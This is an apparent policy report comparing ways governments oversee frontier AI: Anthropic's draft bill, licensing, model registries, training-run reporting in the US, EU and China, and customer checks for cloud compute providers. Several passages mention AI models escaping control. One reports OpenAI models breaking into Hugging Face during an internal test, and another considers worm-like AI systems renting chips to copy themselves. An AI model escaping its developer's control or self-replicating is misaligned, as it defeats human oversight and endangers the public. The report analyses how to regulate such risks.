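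Disagreement over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has been a large obstacle to any federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* gave the House text poor odds, noting that the Trump administration had failed to get preemption into two pieces of legislation in 2025. Some supporters of federal safety rules also object to preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

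Anthropic's proposal goes further than disclosure. In June the company published a policy framework that called for binding rules and for legal authority to block a deployment. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) lists the four dangers that the framework said would justify blocking one: help with biological weapons, major cyber threats, uncontrolled AI behaviour and dangerous automated research. Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, describes the bill as an early, private draft that competes with several others.

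The June framework, as Baker Botts summarises it, would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. It combines New York's revenue test with something like Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, so it would also cover a start-up that has no sales but a large enough research budget.

Under the draft bill, outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models. The evaluators would have to register with the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts mentions no similar duty for the developers, although the department would know who they were from their incident reports and from the evaluators. An evaluator who found that one of the listed risks was imminent would have 72 hours to tell the department.

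The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model, but could not stop it on its own. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth danger in the June framework, would not qualify. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

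The damage and casualty figures match those in New York's definition of a catastrophic risk, so a developer's quarterly reports to DIGIT would cover harm on the same scale. But the standard of proof is demanding, because the judge would have to predict an event larger than any AI has yet caused, using technical evidence that the developer understands better than the government does. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far by the leading laboratories caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

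Anthropic's interests help explain the design. According to The Next Web, the company was in court in June fighting the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. That gives it a reason to want a judge between itself and the executive branch, and to bar other agencies from acting alone. This doesn't make the safeguard a bad one, since any developer could end up in a dispute with an administration.

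The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Baker Botts does not list registration among the overridden subjects, so New York's register might survive even if much of the surrounding law were overridden. In June, Anthropic had said that state rules should remain in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict as its own proposal, according to Quartz (2026).

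Large developers can influence these bills before anyone introduces them. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI in July, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The report relies on unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence of what the disagreements were.

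The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since reworked, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. An emergency order normally takes effect when the official signs it, and the company can challenge it in court afterwards. That saves time if a model is already doing damage, but a mistaken or politically motivated order could keep a product off the market until a judge lifted it.

A charter would be the closest of these ideas to a full licence. Representative Pramila Jayapal has put forward a charter framework for AI companies but has not introduced it as a bill. National banks already need a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency before they can open, and the office examines them for as long as they stay in business. If AI companies needed a similar charter, the government could turn away a company before it had trained any model.

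### Whether to move from a list to a licence

The best argument for a licence is that some mistakes are irreversible. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, a later court order will not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Officials could use a register to find out whose model it was, which would help an investigation but would not prevent the harm.

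A licence would also require the developer, which knows more than anyone else about its model, to produce evidence that persuades officials the model is safe enough. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would instead have to persuade a judge that the model is dangerous. A developer that wants permission has a strong reason to answer questions fully, but it has much less reason if it only has to file a form, as poor compliance with the rules on reporting clinical trials suggests.

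Critics reply that nobody has written a good enough standard for granting licences, partly because researchers still disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities. Without a clear standard, officials might approve nearly everything, which would falsely reassure the public, or refuse applications for reasons developers could not predict.

The agency's workload would also be heavy. If it had to review every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, it would receive roughly one a week between 2027 and 2030, according to Epoch AI's central projection. Established companies could afford to wait for a decision and hire staff to deal with the agency, but a new competitor might run out of money. Guha and colleagues therefore worry that licensing would protect the incumbents.

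A government could also misuse the power to refuse a licence. An administration could delay a company's licence because officials disliked its executives' politics or its models' answers. A register carries much less of this risk, since officials have little discretion over a list of names and addresses.

A licence also helps only if it covers the stage at which the harm occurs. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, so a licence to release a model would not have covered them. A licence to train or operate a model might have, if it had set conditions on how a company isolates its tests. A law could cover such work, since section 1428 already applies to developing and operating a model as well as deploying it. But officials would then have to inspect activity inside the company, which is a much larger job than reviewing a finished product.

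So far American legislators have mostly chosen the weaker option. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. This is evidence of what can get through a legislature, but it does not show that the modest laws are sufficient, since companies have good reason to accept rules that match what they already do.

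Much of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden while nobody yet knows whether a model is dangerous. If officials need three weeks to find out, a licence requirement makes the developer lose three weeks of sales even if the model is harmless, while a system of court orders lets the public use it for those weeks even if it is dangerous. When a model is available only through a platform, a judge can order the operator to switch it off, which can still limit the damage. That does not work for an open-weight model. The case for prior approval is therefore strongest for very capable models whose developers plan to publish the weights.

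American merger law offers a compromise between requiring a full licence and leaving the government to rush to court to stop a release. Companies planning a large merger must notify the federal government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. If officials object, they have to ask a judge to block the deal. A developer could similarly announce a release in advance and give the government a fixed period to test the model. The release would then go ahead unless a court stopped it. Thirty days might be too short for serious tests, and the government would need skilled staff ready to start at once. It would also need advance notice of the release, which New York's disclosure statement would not provide.

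## Reporting training runs to a government

New York's register will list the companies that train frontier models, but it won't show when one of them has started a training run. Other governments have tried to collect that information, or at least facts about each finished model. A typical report would name the developer and give the model's size, the computation and data used to train it, the measures protecting its weights, and the results of any safety tests.

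The timing of a report limits what it can contain. Before training, a developer can describe only its plans, such as how much computation it expects to use and how it will guard the weights, but officials have time to ask questions before the model exists. After training, the developer can report test results and the exact amount of computation it used. By then, its staff may already be using the model.

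### Two designs for a registry

In July 2023 Hadfield and colleagues proposed that developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government registry. The descriptions would be confidential, and developers would not hand over the weights or the data themselves. A secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry, since each already handles related matters. Commerce, for example, administers export controls. Hadfield and colleagues thought the government might be able to start the registry under existing laws.

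With such an entry, an official who suspected that a model was helping a foreign weapons programme would know which company to call and what that company had said the model could do. Hadfield and colleagues also expected the duty to file to help officials tell careful companies from suspicious ones, because most honest developers would file and a developer that avoided filing would deserve a closer look. Officials could only spot such a developer if they had another source of information, such as a compute provider's records.

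The proposal was short, and gave neither a detailed list of fields nor a schedule. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, supplied both. Hadfield co-wrote the paper, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. For each covered model, the developer would report:

| Field | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration number, address and an emergency contact |
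| Version | Name, model family, release date and whether it is still on the market |
| Size | Total parameters, accurate to within 10 per cent, and the average number in use |
| Computation | Total operations, including fine-tuning and retraining, to within 10 per cent |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5 per cent, and types of data, such as text, video or genetic sequences |
| Design | General architecture, with the number and types of layers |
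| Hardware | Total speed of the computing clusters and the name of any cloud provider |
| Openness | Licence, and whether users can get the weights, data or code |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and source code |
| Tests | Methods and results of any evaluations the developer ran |
| Use | Main purposes in plain language, and how the company monitors the model after release |

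An official can check some of these figures against each other. Suppose a developer reports 500 billion parameters in use, 40 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^25 operations. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, twice the reported total, so the official could ask which number was wrong. A dishonest developer could still send false figures that agreed with each other.

McKernon and colleagues left some facts that officials might want out of their proposed registry. Developers would not have to say where their training data came from or whether it was under copyright, because companies would fight that rule and delay the registry. Nor would they have to give the locations of their data centres, since a leaked list could help saboteurs and spies. In 2015, for example, hackers based in China stole records from a US government agency, the Office of Personnel Management, in a breach that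 affected 22.1 million records. To reduce the risk from leaks, only approved officials could read the entries. The public could use a search portal only to find out whether a developer had registered a particular model.

McKernon and colleagues thought the science of testing was too immature to make any particular test compulsory, so developers would list in the tests field only the tests they had chosen to run. Like a capability trigger, this would give a company a reason not to test for dangerous abilities, although officials would see the empty entry and could ask about it.

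### When a developer would have to register

McKernon and colleagues would require registration before a model's public release. They considered requiring it earlier, noting that American drug makers register a new drug before clinical trials begin and that nuclear plants come under review from the design phase. They decided against this for AI because an early registry entry would be less reliable and because developers build many experimental models they never release.

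They accepted that a model could do harm before release, for example if it escaped during a test or someone stole its weights. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models got out during an internal test, makes this objection more serious than it was in 2024. If any of those models were unreleased, a registry of this design would not have listed them.

After the first filing, developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They could group similar models into a family and file only the name of a new version instead of a full entry, unless the version exceeded the family's most capable member by 20 per cent in size, computation, data or a dangerous ability. A version released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family.

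The 20 per cent rule would save a lot of paperwork, but a developer could get around it by increasing computation in small steps. Suppose the first version took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and later ones took 1.4, 1.65 and 1.95 × 10^26. Each increase is under 20 per cent, but the last version took over 60 per cent more operations than the first. The twice-yearly update should reveal most such increases. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry would reveal them immediately.

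### The American reports

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies developing "dual-use foundation models" report on current and planned training. Such models are large, general-purpose and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies had to describe the training and how they protected it, say who owned and held the models' weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

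The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can supply the country's defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security regularly uses this power to survey whole industries. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's note from the same day, said the answers were meant to reveal some of AI companies' most sensitive projects.

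In September 2024 the bureau proposed to turn the one-off survey into a regular duty. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) summarises it. A developer would have to email the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The email would only have to identify the activity. The bureau would then send detailed questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have another 14 days to complete an incomplete reply and seven days to clarify a complete one. A company with no further runs would have to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters, and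 could then stop.

The duty would have applied to American companies and their foreign branches, citizens and permanent residents, and anyone located in the United States. An American developer could not have avoided it by renting chips in another country, but a foreign company that trained its models abroad would not have had to report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the reports would be vital to ensuring that models were safe, reliable and resistant to cyberattack. The legal text, which had to fit the Defense Production Act, was mostly about military supply. Officials would use the answers to decide whether the government should encourage companies to build certain models, which models were secure enough for military equipment, and where to invest in defences against hostile use. The proposal gave them no power to halt a training run. If a company had reported that its model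 could help a novice make a biological weapon, the bureau could have asked more questions and helped the government prepare, but it would have needed another law to stop the release.

Much of the argument over the proposal was about how often companies should report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, told the department that it had not justified quarterly reports and should ask for annual ones. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers and add little useful information. The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and thought at most 15 companies were over the thresholds. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 83 hours a quarter, which is very little for a company that can afford a training run that large. Annual reports would also miss a lot, since a company could plan, start and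 finish a run between two of them.

Other groups asked for more. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, calls for fuller quarterly reports, a register of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for employees. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also calls for employees and outsiders to be able to report. An employee channel would have addressed a weakness in the proposal, which left the bureau relying on each company's own account of its tests.

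AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The law firm Wiley wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that it was unclear what would happen to the projects the order had started. The revocation removed the instruction to require the reports but did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use the Act to require them again.

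In June 2026, Trump signed an order that instead invites developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models", which The Washington Times (2026) describes as models above a certain level of cyber capability. The government can test such a model for 30 days before release. Some people had pushed for a compulsory scheme, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), but the final text is voluntary and says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Officials may learn more from testing a model than from reading a company's answers about it, but developers can refuse early access, and the scheme does not require anyone to report a training run.

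### Europe's two-week notification

Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the condition for systemic risk, which usually means that its training has passed 10^25 operations. They must do this within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well before a large run, so a developer that has set aside enough chips for 10^26 operations already knows that its model will pass the threshold and can't wait until training ends to report it.

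The notification must show that the model meets the condition. For most models this means giving an estimate of the training computation, so the Commission learns much less at this stage than the American bureau would have from its questions. Developers must also keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. McKernon and colleagues note that this includes the model's architecture and number of parameters.

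When reporting a model above the threshold, a developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also give this classification to an unreported model that it discovers. The developer of such a model can ask for a new assessment after six months.

Article 52 does not require a licence, since the developer can keep training while it waits for a reply. But notification has direct consequences, because a developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, by contrast, reporting a run would have led only to more questions.

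Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list. Developers file notifications in confidence, so outsiders can't easily tell how many the Commission has received or whether any developer has failed to send one. The AI Accountability Lab could count missing summaries of training data because the law requires companies to publish them. The best outside check on notifications would be to compare the Commission's list with independent estimates such as Epoch AI's.

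The EU has a second register, for "high-risk" systems such as those that help decide who gets a school place. It includes systems because of how people use them, regardless of the model's size. *AI Model Registries* (2024), an earlier review from McKernon's research group, Convergence Analysis, describes this register as little more than a directory of contacts.

### Filing in China

China started before either of them, in 2021, when it announced a register for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on apps such as TikTok. It later extended the register to software that generates text, images, audio or video, and then to generative AI services. A provider has to file if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning it could influence what many people think or do.

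China has no compute threshold for filing. A small company with a popular chatbot has to file, while a company that trains a very large model and uses it only for internal research does not. Each entry in the register includes the provider's name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and its self-assessment report. Convergence Analysis concluded that the register is mainly a way to keep algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims.

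On paper, a provider files within ten days of publishing the algorithm, so providers notify the government after the event. In practice, public chatbots have needed clearance before launch. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators had cleared it and several rivals. Providers of these services have to complete a security assessment as well as the filing, and a company that launched without clearance would risk an order to withdraw. The filing therefore works as a licence, as pesticide "registration" does in the United States.

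The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes lists of the services that have completed the process. By the end of March 2025 it had counted 346 generative AI services. This is far more than the number of frontier models in the world, because many of the services are modest and several can run on the same model. The total shows that a government can process hundreds of filings. But the filings mostly concern what a service may say to the public, so they would be a poor guide to which Chinese companies were planning the largest training runs.

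### One training run in all three systems

The table compares the three systems. The American column describes the 2024 proposal.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A run over 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of more than 10^20 a second | Usually a general-purpose model over 10^25 operations | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
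| Timing | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months | Two weeks after the developer knows that the model will qualify | Ten days after publication on paper, but before launch for public chatbots |
| Contents | Notice of the run, then answers about security, weights and tests | Information showing that the model qualifies | Provider, field of use and self-assessment |
| Who can read it | Officials | The Commission, with a public list of models | The regulator, with a public list of services |

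Suppose an American company decides on 1 February to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It plans to train from 1 June to 31 August and to release the model in all three markets on 1 November.

Under the American proposal, the company would have notified the bureau by 15 April, because that notice covered everything planned up to 15 October. If the bureau had sent its questions on 25 April, the answers would have been due on 25 May, a week before training began. But if the company had made its decision on 20 April, just after the deadline, the next notice would have been due on 15 July, six weeks into the run.

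The company would have to notify the European Commission by the middle of February, two weeks after the decision. It might argue that its plans could still change and that it could not be certain until the model passed the threshold. At a steady speed, the run would pass 10^25 operations about eight days after it started, so even under that interpretation the company would have to notify the Commission by about 22 June.

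The company would not report the run itself to Chinese regulators. After training, it would have to submit its material to them early enough to get clearance for a public launch on 1 November. If clearance took two months, that would mean submitting almost as soon as the run ended. The company would file nothing in China if it decided not to offer the service there.

McKernon and colleagues' registry would also receive nothing until shortly before 1 November, but would then get the fullest technical description of the finished model. The European notice would come more than eight months earlier and contain much less information. A government could combine the two by asking for a short notice before the run and a full entry before release. The American proposal came close to this, since the government would receive a brief notice, send detailed questions, and ask again every quarter.

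### What officials would learn from a filing

Developers already publish reports on many of their models, and some describe safety tests at length. Each company decides what to include and usually publishes the report when it releases the model. The reports leave out much of the basic information, which is why many of Epoch AI's compute figures are only rough estimates. Registry figures accurate to within 10 per cent would be a large improvement, and officials could use them to compare developers by the same measure.

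More importantly, the government would learn about models that don't have a public report yet. If three companies told an official that each would start a run ten times larger than any before it, the government could hire testers and prepare before the models arrived. Officials would also learn who holds the weights and how well the company protects them, which few developers would want to describe fully in public. However, outside researchers couldn't check a confidential report as they can a public one, so a false entry could go uncorrected for years if officials lacked the skill or time to find it.

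Governments have acted on filings to very different degrees. Chinese regulators have made companies wait for clearance before opening chatbots to the public. In the EU, a notification automatically brings a model under stricter duties, even if no official reads it closely. There is no well-known case of the American government changing or delaying a training run because of what a company reported under Order 14110.

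That is weak evidence that the American reports were useless. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish what companies tell them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, so a report could have been useful without the public learning of it. The scheme also ended before many models had reached its threshold of 10^26 operations. In September 2024 the bureau believed that all or virtually all models in use had needed fewer, and the order lasted only four months more.

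## Identifying the customers of cloud and data-centre companies

Officials could check a developer's account of its training runs against the records of the company that rented it the chips, and could use the same records to find developers that never filed a report. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who customers were before renting them advanced AI chips. The two researchers wanted the government to know who was training the most powerful models. They also wanted to close a gap in its export controls, since Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips could still rent them over the internet.

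### The checks that Egan and Heim proposed

The checks would apply to any customer whose total use of computing power, counted in operations, passed a threshold. The provider can work out this total from its bills. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Officials would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as algorithms improved or raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

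Suppose the threshold is 2.1 × 10^25 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. A real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, so the cluster would do about 4 × 10^18 operations a second. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which this customer would reach after about 30 and 49 days. It would cross the threshold after 61 days, and the provider would then cut off its access if it had not completed the identity checks.

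Providers would rarely need these warnings. Customers who want thousands of scarce chips have to ask for them in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider usually knows about a very large project before it starts. Egan and Heim also expected few customers to fall near the threshold, because most use far less or far more computing power.

The provider's total includes the computation developers use to try out and refine their methods before the final training run. Egan and Heim note that total use could be two to four times what the training itself took, so a developer whose final run needed 10^25 operations might have rented enough capacity for 3 × 10^25. An official could use the provider's total to catch a developer that reported too much computation, but a total larger than the reported figure would not prove that the developer had reported too little.

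Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would collect its name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and each beneficial owner, it would record their full name, any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. It would check these details against official registers at home and abroad. Companies already give much of this information to their banks, so Egan and Heim expected them to have it ready. To catch shell companies, they also suggested that a government team run its own spot checks, which would be practical with so few customers.

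The customer would then explain in general terms what it wanted the chips for, and name anyone it planned to sublet them to. The provider would watch for use that did not fit the explanation. For example, a company might say it was running a finished model for the public, while its use of the chips looked like training.

Some customers would match a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The clearest matches would be companies on an American sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive certain American goods only under licence. Other warning signs would include unclear funding, a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need, large flows of data to or from a country of concern, and a director with a current post at a research institution from such a country. Several of these signs are weak by themselves, since many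 harmless companies have a director who teaches in Beijing or an office that sends data there. If every such company counted as high-risk, officials would receive many useless reports.

Providers would keep records of whom they had supplied or refused, but would report only the high-risk customers. This partly conflicts with the aim of showing officials who is developing the most advanced models. An ordinary American start-up could train a model the size of GPT-4, pass every check and never appear in a report. To learn about it, the government would have to request the provider's records or add such customers to the high-risk profile.

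A customer could also stay below the threshold by renting from several providers. Egan and Heim want providers to compare their customer lists. Competitors who exchange such information may break antitrust law, so the government would first have to issue guidance or change the law. For the comparison, Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing any others.

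### What bills and network traffic reveal

A bill alone can disprove some claims about what a customer trained. A customer that used H100s for a total of one million chip-hours cannot have done more than 3.6 × 10^24 operations with 16-bit numbers, even if every chip ran at full speed. Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the chip's speed and raises the maximum to about 7.2 × 10^24. Either way, the customer did not use those chips to train a model with 10^25 operations.

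The layout of a cluster and its network traffic give clues to what the customer is doing. Training one large model takes thousands of chips that exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and produce a regular pattern of traffic for weeks. A finished model can run on many small groups of chips. These groups answer different users, exchange little data with each other, and are busiest when the users are awake. In 2023 Egan and Heim suggested studying network traffic for such differences.

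Training may be harder to tell from ordinary use than Heim and colleagues expected, now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning. In such training, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks similar to answering users. A cloud customer could also disguise its activity. Heim and colleagues list such disguise as an unsolved problem, along with finding other measurable signs of dangerous work.

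### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers in regulation, which go beyond checking identities. As a securer, the provider protects its buildings and networks so that thieves cannot copy a customer's model. As a record keeper, it stores basic information about who used how much computing power, which investigators could need after an accident or attack. As a verifier, it confirms facts about the customer and its work, such as whether a developer that passed the reporting threshold told the government. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

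Governments already require airlines to do similar work by maintaining security plans, keeping passenger records, checking identities and sometimes refusing boarding. Compute providers also have legal duties to report images of child sexual abuse. But a compute provider can't verify a safety test as easily as an airline can compare a passport with a face.

Enforcement gives the provider the most power over its customers. If it wrongly stopped a two-month training run in the sixth week, the developer could lose millions of dollars and its place in the queue for chips. Some providers train their own models or have invested in a developer, and so might gain from a rival's trouble. Heim and colleagues expect only a limited effect on competition because the duties would apply to a few very large customers. But those customers are the provider's most serious competitors, so a regulator should decide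 whether to cut one off, except in an emergency.

An emergency might involve an AI system with no customer behind it. Heim and colleagues mention that a provider could shut down a system that spreads like a computer worm. Egan and Heim earlier pointed out that checking that a customer is a genuine legal entity would also make it harder for such a system to rent more chips and copy itself onto them. The check would not stop a system that used its own developer's account.

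### The 2024 federal proposal and California's SB 1047

The first American attempt to turn these ideas into rules applied to foreign customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign account holders, because hackers abroad were renting American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for these companies to also report foreign customers who trained very capable AI models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

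American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have needed a "customer identification program", which Heim and colleagues describe as essentially know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The identity checks had no minimum amount of computing power, so they would have applied to a student abroad with one small server as well as to a company with 10,000 chips. Only the duty to report AI training depended on the model. American customers were exempt, but providers would still have had to question every customer enough to find out which were foreign. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the records to American customers who trained frontier models, since dangerous work could also happen in the United States.

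The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order but kept his own order on identifying foreign customers.

California's legislature addressed domestic customers in SB 1047, an AI safety bill it passed in August 2024. The bill applied to operators of computing clusters that could do at least 10^20 operations a second, equal to 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the numbers. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, ask for its business purpose and record how it paid. The operator also had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and repeat the checks each time the customer used that much computing power again.

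SB 1047 would have required the operator to keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. These requirements would have applied wherever the customer was based.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. This objection applied to the bill as a whole, so the veto is little evidence of whether the customer checks would have worked. The law that California later adopted puts duties on developers and leaves out the customer checks.

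### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The federal government addressed cloud customers again in November 2026, this time through its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November, while the bureau was still inviting comments. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires, but it covers chips that AI companies already use.

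Companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to obtain these chips, even for offices elsewhere, but many appeared free to rent them from data centres in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links these rentals to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the biggest importers of American AI chips, although smuggling probably accounted for part of that rise.

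Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The bureau decides applications case by case.

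A supplier cannot avoid the rule by asking no questions, because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. The bureau expects suppliers to find out how the data centre checks its customers. Those checks must show whether people or companies from the listed countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

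Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan. The checks show that one of the data centre's customers, a software company registered in Ireland, will rent 1,000 of the chips and has its ultimate parent in Shanghai. The server maker then needs a licence. If instead a Shanghai fund owns only 10 per cent of the Irish company and does not control it, the company is not covered, but the checks should still reveal the holding. The bureau wants to know about such holdings so that Chinese groups cannot escape the rule through spin-offs and restructuring.

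The rule also covers indirect access. A data centre might rent chips to a permitted company that uses them to train or run models for a Chinese one, so data centres also have to learn something about their customers' customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

The duties continue after the sale. If the Japanese data centre had no Chinese customers at first and took on a large one two years later, its operator would need a licence for the change, even if it had bought the servers second-hand. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement. The supplier must also keep records of the data centre's customer checks.

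Data centres that already supplied a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Because they must have the licence by then, an operator that applies in late January could miss the deadline through no fault of its own. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions" and might be unable to buy their next generation of chips.

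The bureau made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. A Chinese shopping company can therefore rent a large cluster abroad to rank its products, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. According to WilmerHale, the definition excludes any system that generates new content, so the company could not use the exception for a chatbot or for software that writes product descriptions.

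Section 744.24 does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it. The unfinished proposal of 2024 would have required the provider to identify that customer. Treating the two cases differently makes some sense, because American officials can more easily investigate a data centre in Virginia and order it to stop. But the new rule does not require the operator to tell them about the customer.

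Another part of the rule requires a licence for the chips themselves in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents them. Chips are exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but suppliers that rely on this exemption must send the bureau monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination where a licence is now required, with an exemption for certain approved companies.

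### How much computing power the threshold allows

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. A total TPP of 12,000,000 is therefore equal to about 758 H100s. The National Law Review worked out the equivalent for newer hardware.

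| Chip or rack | TPP of each | Number needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

If each H100 runs at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, 758 of them together do about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate they would take about ten and a half years to reach New York's legal threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations, and just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. No leading developer would spend ten years on a training run, because the model would be obsolete long before the run finished.

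The rule therefore aims to do much more than find the largest training runs. SB 1047 applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, more than 100 times the speed of 758 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and nobody enforced, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to prevent American chips from being used for "training or running" advanced models, and it fears their use in weapons and cyber-espionage as well as in frontier research.

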